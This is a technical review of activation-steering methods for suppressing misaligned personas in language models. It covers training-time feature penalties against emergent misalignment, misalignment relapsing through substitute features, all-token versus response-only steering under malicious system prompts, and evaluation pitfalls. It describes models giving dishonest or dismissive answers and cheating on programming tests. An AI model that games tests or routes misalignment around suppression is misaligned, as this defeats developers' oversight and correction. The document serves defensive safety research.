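During training, the penalty compares each feature's activation with its activation in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. It applies only when a feature linked to misalignment is more active than in the copy, or when a feature that misalignment weakens is less active. The penalty resembles a ceiling or floor set separately for each token, except that it discourages activations from crossing the limit instead of forcing them back.

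Without the penalty, a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on 29 test prompts that the researchers had not used to choose the features. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with negligible incoherence. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Much of that incoherence seems to have come from the later layers adapting to the penalty, because freezing them gave a similar reduction in misaligned answers, from 38% to 3%, and kept incoherence close to its starting level.

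The same 20 features also worked for other subjects. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice or insecure code, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned most of the narrow bad behaviour they were trained on. In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, projecting out the persona during training also removed the reckless advice.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked 20 random features, misalignment did not change. Blocking the 20 features that had changed most during fine-tuning, chosen without any steering test, reduced it only partly, so many of the features that shift evidently don't drive the behaviour. Blocking more of the steering-tested features reduced misalignment further.

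Even with the full set of features blocked, misalignment gradually returned under strong penalties when training continued for additional epochs (passes through the training data). Wang and colleagues showed that steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona lowers its training loss on incorrect advice, so training favours any substitute for the blocked features.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment returned mostly through other features at or before the blocked layer. It still returned when they froze all the later layers, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. When they repeated the search on the relapsed model, they found new features at layer 20 that could also steer misalignment. Blocking these together with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower.

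In another test, as the relapsed model generated text, the researchers replaced its entire layer-20 vector at each token with the one the original model computed for the same text. Misalignment disappeared, with no increase in incoherence or refusals. Editing this one layer can therefore be enough to remove the misalignment, even though blocking 20 features there was not. The replacement is hardly practical, because it requires running the trusted original model alongside the misaligned one, but it gives a benchmark for how much a clamp at that layer could achieve.

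Unlike with the training penalty, the model can't learn to get around a run-time clamp, because its weights no longer change. But the clamp covers only the features the developer has found, and a model that already expresses the persona through other features will continue to do so. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their penalty with steering after training, using the better of a feature-based and a classifier-based version. Across the six subjects, the penalty removed more misalignment while retaining the same performance on the training task. This favours intervening during fine-tuning if the developer controls it, although the comparison did not include a clamp to zero.

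## Steering every token or only the response

With any of these edits, the experimenter must decide which tokens to steer. All-token steering applies the edit to every token in the prompt (the system prompt and the user's messages) and the response, while response-only steering applies it only to the tokens the model generates. This choice can matter more than the choice of edit. In one test on Llama, the same subtraction at the same layer and strength recovered about three quarters of the model's lost honesty when all tokens were steered, and a fifth when only the response was steered.

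### What later tokens read from the prompt

The difference arises in how attention draws on earlier tokens. Each attention head computes three vectors from a token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much attention the first gives to the second, and the value is the information it receives. If a token gives a share *rⱼ* of its attention to token *j*, whose value is *yⱼ*, the head's output is the weighted average:

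*o = r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + … + rₙyₙ*

The model processes the whole prompt before it generates a response, and stores the keys and values of every prompt token at every layer. It then attends to these stored vectors when it generates each response token, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again.

Suppose an experimenter subtracts a persona direction after layer 26 of an 80-layer model. With all-token steering, the keys and values stored for the prompt in the first 26 layers don't change. The edit then shifts every prompt token's vector, and layers 27 to 80 compute their keys and values from the shifted vectors. During generation, the same edit shifts each response token's vector, and in the later layers that token attends to the prompt's altered keys and values.

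Response-only steering leaves the prompt's stored keys and values unchanged at all 80 layers. The edit removes some of the persona from a response token after layer 26, but the model still attends to the malicious instruction in later layers, which can reintroduce the persona.

Steering every token and steering only the response have almost the same effect when the edit comes after the last layer. Dang and Ngo point out that such an edit never enters the stored keys and values, because no attention follows it.

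An instruction placed before the user's question also changes the activations of the question's tokens, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) note in *Steer Like the LLM*. Even if the question is harmless, these activations may therefore contain part of the persona before the model starts to answer, and only all-token steering modifies them.

An edit could work through the keys, by changing how much attention a token receives, or through the values, by changing the information that token passes to others. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) separated these two effects for refusal in three small models, steering both prompt and response tokens. Freezing all attention scores at their unsteered levels reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. If personas behave like refusal, the malicious instruction receives about as much attention in a steered model as before,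 but the information it passes on is weaker.

Changing the stored vectors can redirect a response without editing the response itself. The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) alters the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and can induce distinct styles of reasoning. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that changing only the stored values had about half the effect of putting the same guidance in the prompt, though the test covered only coding style, on 15 tasks.

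The attention formula also gives a rough estimate of how much weaker a response-only edit is. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the prompt and 10% to the response so far. If those shares stay fixed, and we ignore the rescaling that models apply before attention, subtracting the direction from only the response tokens changes the head's output a tenth as much as subtracting it from every token.

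Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive a general rule for how strong an edit at one position must be to match a weaker edit at many. The required strength is the weaker edit's strength times the total attention on all the positions, divided by the attention on the one. They tested the rule on OLMo 3 7B by replacing an edit at 128 positions with an edit at a single position. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one best matched the attention head's output under the 128-position edit.

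By the same reasoning, a response-only edit in the 90% example would need ten times the coefficient. That would also move each response token's own vector ten times as far and probably ruin the text. The response-only edit is at the greatest disadvantage in the opening words, when there is little response to attend to, and the disadvantage shrinks as the answer grows.

### The first token of the response

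A model predicts each token from the vector at the position before it, so the first response token comes from the last position in the prompt. In a chat model, that position usually holds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A strict response-only edit starts one position later, so it can't change the first token or an answer that is only a single letter.

The omission matters because the first tokens constrain the ones that follow. If the model missed a security hole and opens its reply with "No" when a user asks whether it did, it has denied the mistake before the edit begins.

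Editing only that last prompt position can be effective. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, a model with this single edit was asked for drug synthesis instructions. It began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Zhu and Zhu call the method Prefix Steering and tested it with one and five edited positions on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were safety, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem.

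These short edits often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response and preserved more of the model's general ability. The formatting tasks show that the influence can last, because in them the model reasons through the problem before it writes the final answer. Zhu and Zhu leave open how this happens. The edit may change an internal state that persists, or the first words the model writes may guide the rest.

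The comparison doesn't show whether to edit the prompt. Even "full steering" starts at the last prompt token, so every condition edits that token and none edits the earlier ones. The tasks also involve no malicious system prompt. For additive steering, the available strengths differed by factors of ten, so every setting for full steering may have been either too weak or too strong. A finer grid might reduce the advantage of the short edits.

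A response-only edit against a persona should include the last prompt position. Published descriptions don't always make clear whether it is included. Herbster and colleagues define their response-only condition as steering generated tokens only, which would exclude that position if taken literally.

### Twelve comparisons under a malicious prompt

Herbster and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether to steer every token or only the response. On Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, they tested fixed steering and their target and mirror methods, which edit only tokens on the bad side of a learned boundary. They ran each combination once steering all tokens and once steering only the response. System prompts told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and the tests used 112 honesty scenarios and 40 emotionally difficult messages.

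Without steering, the malicious prompts reduced Llama's honesty score from 93 to 24 and its compassion score from 81 to 25. Qwen's honesty score fell from 94 to 31 and its compassion score from 83 to 20. In the table, the share recovered is the steered score's gain over the malicious baseline, divided by the drop the malicious prompts caused. Each cell gives the result for steering all tokens, then the result for steering only the response.

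| Model and trait | Edit | Trait score | Share of gap recovered | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | Fixed | 75 / 38 | 74% / 20% | 89 / 91 |
| Llama, honesty | Target | 77 / 42 | 77% / 26% | 87 / 89 |
| Llama, honesty | Mirror | 62 / 42 | 55% / 26% | 89 / 91 |
| Llama, compassion | Fixed | 78 / 62 | 95% / 66% | 87 / 93 |
| Llama, compassion | Target | 75 / 62 | 89% / 66% | 91 / 94 |
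| Llama, compassion | Mirror | 71 / 62 | 82% / 66% | 95 / 94 |
| Qwen, honesty | Fixed | 80 / 45 | 78% / 22% | 93 / 91 |
| Qwen, honesty | Target | 66 / 47 | 56% / 25% | 92 / 92 |
| Qwen, honesty | Mirror | 54 / 39 | 37% / 13% | 93 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | Fixed | 71 / 60 | 81% / 63% | 95 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | Target | 77 / 58 | 90% / 60% | 95 / 94 |
| Qwen, compassion | Mirror | 78 / 58 | 92% / 60% | 95 / 95 |

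Steering every token recovered more of the trait than steering only the response in all twelve comparisons, by 9 to 37 points and about 21 on average. Noise is unlikely to explain this, since the smallest difference for honesty is 15 points, nearly three times its standard error if the margins printed beside the scores are standard errors.

Response-only steering generally gives "slightly lower trait recovery" for comparable or better coherence, according to the captions to the original results. "Slightly" may be a fair description for compassion in Llama under the mirror method, where the score is 71 with all-token steering and 62 with response-only steering. It badly understates the difference for honesty, where the response-only edits achieved between about a quarter and a half of the all-token gain. On the judge's scale, a score of 38 falls in the band for minimising and misdirecting,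 while 75 is at the top of the band for partial disclosure.

The benefit to coherence is also less consistent than the captions suggest. Steering only the response raised Llama's coherence by about 2 points on average, and the largest gain, 6 points, came with fixed steering for compassion. Qwen's coherence fell by about 1 point on average, so a developer using it would have given up a good deal of suppression without making the text more coherent.

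Whether steering covered every token or only the response mattered more for honesty than for compassion, possibly because a model can show compassion in almost any sentence. An edit that takes effect a few words late can therefore still affect most of the answer. Honesty in these scenarios depends on whether the model admits a particular mistake, which the opening sentence can settle. Dang and Ngo similarly contrast refusal, which a model decides at a few tokens, with emotional tone, which is spread over the text.

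Heyman and Vandeputte offer another possible reason. They found that a prompt asking for sycophancy changed the activations of Llama-3.2-3B strongly at some response tokens and barely at others. A fixed response-only edit has the same strength at every response token, so it may be too weak at the few where the malicious prompt has the most effect. Weakening the stored instruction reduces that effect at its source. If honesty depends on a few tokens, this would also help explain why honesty suffers more.

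### Whether stronger response-only steering would catch up

Response-only steering may not have reached its limit. In seven of the twelve cases, Herbster and colleagues chose the largest coefficient they tried. Coherence in those cases was between 89 and 95, well above their minimum of about 85, so they could have steered harder. But the same was true of all-token steering in six cases, so stronger settings might have raised the scores of both methods.

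The five comparisons in which neither scope used the largest coefficient are more informative. One of them, fixed steering for honesty in Llama, has the widest gap in the table, at 37 points. Both scopes used a coefficient of 4 there, although the experimenters also tried 5. Under their selection rule, a coefficient of 5 must have failed to improve honesty or pushed coherence below the minimum, so stronger steering doesn't seem likely to close the gap. In the other four comparisons, all for compassion, the gap was 9 to 16 points.

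In nine of the twelve pairs, the two scopes ended up with the same layer and coefficient, but steering every token is still a larger intervention because it changes many more vectors. A better comparison would measure how much of the trait each scope recovers at each level of damage, with a wider range of strengths for the response-only edits.

Repeating the edit across layers might help response-only steering more than raising its strength. All these tests edited a single layer, so attention in later layers could bring the persona back from the unedited prompt. Editing every later layer too could remove what attention adds to the response tokens, which would weaken the effect of the instruction stored in the prompt. Nobody seems to have compared steering every token with steering only the response for projection ablation or activation capping, which researchers usually repeat across layers.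 The table may therefore overstate how much editing the prompt helps with those methods.

A weakness of the all-token results is that Herbster and colleagues extracted their directions and boundaries from response tokens. A direction that separates honest from dishonest responses may not have the same meaning in an instruction or a question. Editing the prompt still worked well, but a direction measured on prompt tokens might work better, or allow the same recovery with a smaller edit.

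### When the persona comes from fine-tuning

A malicious system prompt is close to the best case for all-token steering, because the persona comes from tokens that response-only steering leaves alone. Herbster and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, in which steering the prompt tokens weakens the malicious instruction before generation begins. In emergent misalignment, the prompt may contain nothing malicious to weaken.

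Nobody seems to have compared steering every token with steering only the response on a model misaligned by fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues didn't compare them in the test on their fine-tuned Llama. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports coherent misaligned answers from a base model after a misalignment direction was added to every input and response token. This shows that steering all tokens can induce misalignment, but not whether editing the input tokens was necessary. Lu and colleagues also edit every position when they steer along the Assistant Axis.

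Steering only the response and the last prompt position might be enough for a fine-tuned model, because an ordinary question contains no malicious instruction to weaken. But the fine-tuned weights process the question too. If they already add the persona to the activations at the question's tokens, the stored values will carry it into the response, just as they would carry the effect of an instruction, and response-only steering will again leave part of the cause in place.

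To help decide between these possibilities, a developer could run the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary questions and compare the projections of the prompt tokens onto the persona direction. If the projections barely differ until the response begins, there is little reason to edit the prompt, but a clear shift before then would favour steering every token.

A model that misbehaves only when a trigger phrase appears is an intermediate case, because the cause lies partly in the weights and partly in the context. Steering the prompt tokens could weaken the trigger's influence on later tokens, but only if the trigger's effect already lies along the persona direction at the edited layer. If the persona direction becomes active only in later layers, the edit will not remove it.

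### What editing the prompt can damage

The stored values hold facts and instructions as well as any persona, so subtracting a direction from all of them could make the model misread a document or overlook a request. Only all-token steering has this risk, but there is little direct evidence of how large it is.

With all tokens steered, Llama scored up to 77 and Qwen up to 80 on the honesty scenarios. A model that could no longer read the system prompt's description of its mistake would struggle to score well, so both models could still retrieve many of the relevant facts. This is only a weak test of comprehension, because the descriptions are short and the user asks about the mistake directly.

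Activation capping is also applied at every token, and Lu and colleagues found no measurable loss in instruction following at their best settings. Editing the prompt is evidently not always harmful. But the cap leaves many tokens unchanged, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of subtracting a large fixed amount from every token of a long document.

Herbster and colleagues ran their capability benchmarks, long conversations and toxicity test only while steering every token, so the losses they report can't be compared with losses from response-only steering. We know how much less response-only steering suppresses the persona, but we have only the coherence scores to judge how much damage it avoids.

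MMLU would be a misleading way to fill this gap. If the model answers at once with a letter, it picks that letter while processing the prompt, so a strict response-only edit can't change its score. The edit would appear to preserve ability perfectly even if it ruined longer answers. A fair test needs questions that require several sentences of reasoning, so that steering either every token or only the response could lower the score.

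Response-only steering leaves the question intact, but it can still harm the model's ability in longer answers. When Zhu and Zhu lengthened the steered part of the response in their safety task on OLMo 3 7B, control improved modestly and scores on a harder version of MMLU fell further. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens per question on that benchmark, which gave the edit time to interfere with its reasoning.

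The most useful missing experiment would test how well a steered model understands text that resembles the unwanted persona. A moderator might ask for a summary of an abusive message, or a student might ask about the motives of a fictional murderer. All-token steering could weaken the model's representation of the malice in the text and make its answer too mild. Response-only steering would leave the representation of the source text intact, but could still make the model less likely to describe it plainly. Asking questions with known answers about such texts under both scopes would show how serious the problem is.

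### When to use each scope

Steering every token is the better choice when the prompt may be hostile, as in a persona jailbreak or a malicious system prompt. It matters most for traits such as honesty, where the first few words can commit the model to a bad answer. The developer can limit the damage by using a conditional edit, such as the mirror method, but in both models fixed steering on all tokens recovered more honesty.

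Response-only steering suits applications where the system prompt is trusted and the model must read user documents accurately, especially when the goal is to change the model's tone. The edit should begin at the last prompt position. If it suppresses the persona too little, the developer can repeat it at later layers or extend it to the system prompt while leaving the document tokens unedited, but no published work has tested either variant against a persona.

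For a model misaligned by fine-tuning, the developer should test both all-token and response-only steering on that model. All-token steering is a reasonable starting point if suppression is urgent, since it has the stronger record overall, but that record comes from cases where the misalignment was in the prompt.

How a service handles stored keys and values can also restrict the choice. All-token steering has to be active while the model reads the prompt, so a service that reuses stored keys and values for a shared system prompt must recompute them with the edit on. Response-only steering can start partway through a conversation without recomputing them. In later turns, however, the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt. If the service reprocesses the conversation each turn and edits only the newest reply, it will store the earlier replies without the edit. To prevent this, it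 should mark those replies as response tokens and steer them again.

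## Choosing layer and strength, and comparing methods fairly

The developer must choose settings for every edit, and a poor choice can make a good method look useless or a damaging one look safe. Herbster and colleagues got their best compassion scores in Llama from fixed subtraction at layer 29, but strong subtraction beyond layer 30 severely damaged coherence. The results of any comparison therefore depend partly on how well the experimenters tuned each method.

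The procedure below combines practices from several studies:

1. Measure the trait, coherence and general ability of the unsteered model, with and without the unwanted persona.
2. Try the edit at layers in the middle of the model, then vary the strength at the best few.
3. Discard settings that lower coherence below a stated share of its unsteered level, such as 90%.
4. Compare the remaining methods at settings that suppress the trait equally.
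5. Run neutral prompts and record how often the edit changes a token, and by how much.
6. Test long conversations.
7. Repeat the test with a random direction.

The developer should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report the results on another.

### Finding the layer

Herbster and colleagues tested 19 combinations of method and strength at each of Llama's 80 layers, or 1,520 settings for each trait. A developer with a new model needs far fewer. All three methods worked poorly at the earliest and latest layers, so the developer can focus on the middle ones. The same ranges of coefficients worked for every trait, and the differences between layers were large enough to detect with a small set of prompts. Testing every second layer from 16 to 48 at one strength per method would take 51 runs, and trying all 19 combinations at the best layer would bring the total to about 70.

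Each model needs its own search for the best layer. The best layers were 29% to 40% of the way through Llama but halfway through Qwen. The best layer also depends on the type of edit. Activation capping worked best in bands of layers about three quarters of the way through.

The classifier's performance is only a rough guide to the best layer to steer. In Llama, honest and dishonest text were furthest apart near layer 32, but steering for honesty worked best at layer 26. A better check is to compare the steered responses with those of the aligned model, using a separate network that measures similarity in meaning. Herbster and colleagues found that similarity peaked around layers 23 to 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion. These layers also did best on the judge's scores, so the choice doesn't depend on the judge alone.

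Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched over layers and coefficients in two stages on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first stage tried every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1. The second tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 on the nine layers around the best one. Raj then chose the layer with the largest combined gain from steering towards the behaviour and away from it. A developer who only wants to suppress a persona should count only the gain from steering away, because the best layer for amplifying a trait may not be the best for suppressing it.

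The best layer can also change with the strength, so it helps to retest a few neighbouring layers at the final strength. Herbster and colleagues found that small changes in layer or coefficient made fixed subtraction much worse, while their target and mirror methods worked over a wider range. A setting whose neighbours work almost as well is safer than an isolated peak, whose score may be due to chance.

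### Limiting the damage

With an honest system prompt, the unsteered Llama model scores 95 for coherence, so the 90% rule discards settings that score below 85.5. Because the rule applies to the average score, a setting that turned about a tenth of the answers into gibberish and left the rest unchanged could still pass. This makes the rule similar to the 10% limit on incoherent answers that Wang and colleagues used.

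Herbster and colleagues measured coherence on responses to malicious prompts, which can miss damage to ordinary use. In one of their tests, the system prompt told Llama to be hostile and abusive. Fixed subtraction at a coefficient of 3 raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, with coherence at 97% of the aligned level. But on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to ordinary instructions, the steered model won only 6% of comparisons at that coefficient, when 50% would indicate no loss of quality. The two tests used different layers (26 and 29), which may explain part of the gap, since fixed subtraction is sensitive to the layer.

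Raj avoids this problem by limiting the loss of ability directly. The procedure measures the change in accuracy on three benchmarks and takes the lower end of each 95% confidence interval. If *Lₖ(α)* is that lower end for benchmark *k* at coefficient *α*, the setting is acceptable when:

*min L₁(α), L₂(α), L₃(α) ≥ −ε*

Here *ε* is the largest loss the developer will accept. Among the acceptable coefficients, Raj chose the one that changed the behaviour most, then tested it on new questions without adjusting it further. Raj included zero among the candidates to allow for the possibility that no steering was worthwhile.

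The behavioural gains carried over well to the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but preserving ability was harder. With an allowed ability loss of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behavioural and the ability tests on new data. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five.

Some settings may fail a one-point limit on accuracy loss because of noise. Suppose steering changes whether the model answers correctly on 5% of 1,500 questions, about the size of Raj's tests, and corrects as many answers as it spoils. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change extends about 1.1 points below zero, so a harmless setting fails. A developer who wants a limit that small needs more questions.

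Raj found that settings that passed the chosen benchmarks could still harm performance on other tests, and that their effect on multiple-choice answers transferred unevenly to free writing. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven side effects in two Gemma 2 models and found that the ranking of methods changed from one side effect to another. An average over many tests can therefore hide the loss that matters most in a particular application. The same paper found that no steering method dominated a simple prompt once it counted all the side effects, so the comparison should also include a prompt that asks for the wanted behaviour.

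### When a broken model looks repaired

The coherence limit also guards against mistaking a breakdown in the model's output for successful removal of the persona, the error that *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* warns about. When the researchers steered Qwen3.5-27B towards misalignment, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.32% at a strength of 1 to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and 0% at 5.

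The model's average coherence fell from 94.05 at a strength of 1 to 4.30 at a strength of 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to be considered for the misalignment count. None of those four was misaligned, so someone who saw only the last figure might think that the model had recovered. With so few answers, though, a true misalignment rate of about 50% would be hard to rule out. The experiment added a misaligned direction instead of subtracting one, but the scoring error would be the same for an edit meant to suppress a persona.

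A simple formula shows how large the error can be. If a share *d* of the answers is degenerate and a share *r* of the remaining answers is misaligned, the measured rate is:

*(1 − d)r*

If a model's *r* is 40% and none of its answers are degenerate, its measured rate is also 40%. If steering makes a quarter of its answers degenerate and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 30%.

Mukherjee and colleagues limit this effect by discarding any evaluation in which 25% or more of the responses are degenerate. Their judge labels each response as showing the persona, not showing it, or degenerate, which means incoherent, nonsensical or severely repetitive. They instruct the judge not to label advice degenerate when it is merely unsafe. The rule excludes settings that make the model's output collapse, but a setting that does moderate damage could pass and, by the formula above, still show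 a false reduction of nearly a quarter.

Reporting the misalignment rate among coherent answers, alongside the share of degenerate ones, removes the arithmetic error. The rate can still be biased, because steering may make some kinds of answers degenerate more often than others. For example, if long harmful answers become incoherent while short refusals stay coherent, the rate will look too low.

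Response length is another warning sign that is easy to check. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion with fixed subtraction, the average response grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. They cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so most must have reached the limit or come close to it. But the same method didn't lengthen Qwen's responses, so a normal length doesn't prove that the text is sound.

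### What the edits cost Llama

Herbster and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of side effects. The table below gives trait scores under malicious prompts and MMLU accuracy at the same settings, with all tokens steered. The figures for fixed subtraction are approximate because Herbster and colleagues report those losses only as rounded differences.

| Edit | Honesty score | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU, compassion steering |
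|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The mirror method preserved the most knowledge for both traits. More surprisingly, the target method lost more knowledge than fixed subtraction under honesty steering, even though it is meant to spare ordinary tokens. Neutral tokens in Llama often fall near the honesty boundary or on its dishonest side (see the section on clamping).

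In the earlier example, a neutral token at 6 is only 0.5 past the boundary, but the target method at its strong setting moves it 22 units, to −16. The mirror method at its chosen strength of 4 moves it 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 units, to 2, which happens to be the ordinary average.

Distance can't be the whole explanation, because fixed subtraction at a coefficient of 4 would move every token in the example by 28 units, yet it degraded Llama less than the target method did. This may be because subtraction preserves the differences between tokens, whereas the target method gives every edited token the same projection and opens a wide gap between tokens on either side of the boundary.

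*Thinking Leakage* (2026) offers some support for this. It concerns models that can answer with or without reasoning first, but still reason when they are supposed to answer directly. The researchers tried to remove this leaked reasoning by subtracting a constant or by pinning every token's projection to one value. At the same dose, pinning led to more degenerate repetition, which they attribute to the lost variation between tokens. Subtraction removed more of the leaked reasoning but lowered accuracy more, and some of that loss came from general disruption.

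### Measuring the edit on neutral text

A developer can detect the target method's problem before running a benchmark by measuring the average distance that the edit moves a token on neutral prompts. In the common form, this is the average of *|g(p) − p|*. For the two ordinary tokens in the three-token example, at 3 and 1, the average is 6 for a subtraction of 6, 2 for projection ablation and 0 for a ceiling of 3.

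It also helps to record the share of neutral tokens that the edit changes. Subtraction changes all of them, and ablation changes nearly all. For the mirror method, a high share and a small average distance suggest that neutral text lies just past the boundary, so the edit should do little harm. Honesty steering with the target method lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, which supports Herbster and colleagues' view that the loss in Llama comes from where that model's boundary lies.

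In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) include neutral text when they set a ceiling. They wanted to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks whose tests it could not honestly pass. They plotted the projections of reasoning passages in which the model plans to cheat, passages in which it declines to, and all other passages. A lower ceiling suppresses cheating more but changes more of the other reasoning, and the plot shows developers this trade-off in advance.

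### A better edit or a weaker one?

The mirror method also suppressed the persona least in Llama, so part of its advantage may come from being a weaker edit. A fair comparison would require weakening fixed subtraction until it also scored 62 for honesty, then measuring MMLU again. Herbster and colleagues don't report that comparison, but it can be roughly estimated.

Fixed subtraction raised honesty by 51 points and the mirror method raised it by 38. If honesty rises in proportion to the coefficient, fixed subtraction would match the mirror method at about 75% of its original coefficient. Its MMLU loss would then fall from 13 points to about 10 if the damage also grows in proportion, or to about 7 if the damage grows with the square of the coefficient, which is still about twice the mirror method's loss of 3.3.

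But the gain in honesty may level off at higher strengths, so a much smaller coefficient might be enough. If a coefficient of 2 instead of 4 already produced a score of 62, and damage grew with the square of the coefficient, the loss would be about 3 points and the mirror method's advantage would disappear. The two MMLU scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this is the case.

The mirror method's smaller loss on MMLU is unlikely to come entirely from its being a weaker edit. At these same settings, fixed subtraction reached 77.1% on the honesty benchmark MASK and the mirror method reached 75.5%, so by that measure they suppressed dishonesty almost equally. Yet fixed subtraction lowered the MMLU score by 13 points, compared with about 3 for the mirror method.

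The toxicity test supports the same conclusion. Even at its weakest setting, fixed subtraction reduced Llama's AlpacaEval win rate to 37%, while the mirror method kept it between 49% and 53% at every strength. No tested strength of fixed subtraction preserved as much ability as the strongest mirror edit, which raised non-toxicity to 79.0. Weakening fixed subtraction to match that non-toxicity score would therefore not have closed the gap in win rate, at least within the range tested.

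For two traits in Qwen, the mirror method suppressed more than fixed subtraction and did less harm to capability. It scored 78 against 71 for compassion, and 93.3 against 86.0 for non-toxicity. Its MMLU score stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model's, whereas fixed subtraction lowered the score under compassion steering. For honesty, however, fixed subtraction scored 80 and the mirror method only 54, with equal coherence, and Herbster and colleagues mention no MMLU loss for fixed subtraction at that setting. A developer whose main concern is honesty in Qwen could reasonably prefer fixed subtraction.

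Some researchers match methods by the size of the edit instead of its effect. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses the rotation angle to match methods that rotate the activation vector, but gives ordinary additive steering its own range of coefficients. Matching by angle shows which method has the largest effect for a given change to the activations. A developer usually needs to know which method does the least damage for a given amount of suppression, which requires matching by trait score.

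### Repetition in long conversations

Testing only single answers can miss damage that builds up over a conversation, because each steered reply becomes part of the context for the next. Herbster and colleagues tested for this by having a steered model with the malicious prompt talk to an unsteered model playing the user. For honesty, they ran 20 five-turn conversations in which the steered model had to account for a serious failure of its own, such as publishing a secret access key. The user asked about a different part of the failure in each turn. For compassion, they ran 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user.

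They measured the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both shares rise in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so only the difference from the unsteered model is informative.

All three methods kept the wanted trait across the turns. In the honesty conversations, the replies also stayed coherent, but fixed subtraction produced the most repetition, the target method less, and the mirror method the least, close to the level of the honest unsteered model. A judge's coherence ratings of each reply evidently don't reflect repetition across turns.

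The compassion conversations showed more damage. Coherence under fixed subtraction declined over the ten turns, and repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. Repetition rose less under the target method and stayed stable under the mirror method. A single-turn test at the same layer and coefficient would have missed most of this.

Ten turns is still short for a model that works as an agent. The programming sessions that Meek and colleagues studied ran for up to 120 turns and averaged about 80,000 tokens and three hours on one processor. Tests that long are practical only for the last few candidate settings.

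Speed and memory use hardly affect the choice between the edits. The difference in speed was negligible, as mentioned earlier, and memory use rose by only 0.3 GB from 141.7 GB. Herbster and colleagues timed one conversation at a time, so anyone running a service that processes many together should repeat the measurement. Their edits act at one layer, but repeating them at all 80 should still add little computation, because each edit needs only a dot product and a vector addition per token.

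### Testing a random direction

Part of an edit's effect may come from disturbing the model in general, as may have happened in Kelkar and colleagues' work on Qwen. Steering with a random vector of the same length measures that part. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports this control for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At every strength tested, random vectors shifted the next-token probabilities 54% to 60% as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence (zero means no change). Both also lowered MMLU scores by a similar small amount.

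*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions produced modest gains on JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. A gain on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a persona direction unless it clearly exceeds the gain from random directions.

A random vector of equal length is a fairly lenient control, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and it mostly misses the important ones. Raj adds two stricter controls: a direction computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and a direction that disturbs the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned one does. The learned directions clearly outperformed all three controls.

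A conditional edit needs a slightly different control. A fairer control would use the real direction to determine which tokens to edit and how far to move them, then move those tokens the same distance along a random direction. If the random direction had its own boundary, the edit might act on different tokens and move them by different amounts.

### What separate comparisons can show

No published study seems to have run subtraction, projection ablation and clamping on the same misaligned model. The available comparisons each cover only part of the question:

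| Study | Edits compared | Behaviour | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | Subtraction, target, mirror | Dishonesty, dismissiveness and toxicity from a prompt | No ablation |
| Meek and colleagues | Addition, ceiling, floor | Cheating on programming tests | No ablation |
| *Thinking Leakage* | Subtraction, pinning to one value | Leaked reasoning | Not a persona |
| Wu and colleagues | Addition, feature clamping | Ordinary concepts | No suppression |
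| Nadaf; Drake and Eberstadt | Ablation, random ablation | Misalignment from fine-tuning | No other edit at run time |

Meek and colleagues come closest to a three-way test, and they made all their edits at layer 35 of Qwen3.5-27B. They found that conditional edits significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of coherence or ability, and changed the activations less than uniform addition did. But they used the floor only with a direction towards a written set of rules against cheating, so its results can't be compared directly with those of a ceiling on the cheating direction.

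A study that compares two edits can show which works better for the model, trait and direction it tested. If a mirror edit beats subtraction in one model and subtraction beats pinning in another, it doesn't follow that the mirror edit would beat pinning in either model. The ranking of edits can change even within a study, as it did between honesty and compassion in Qwen.

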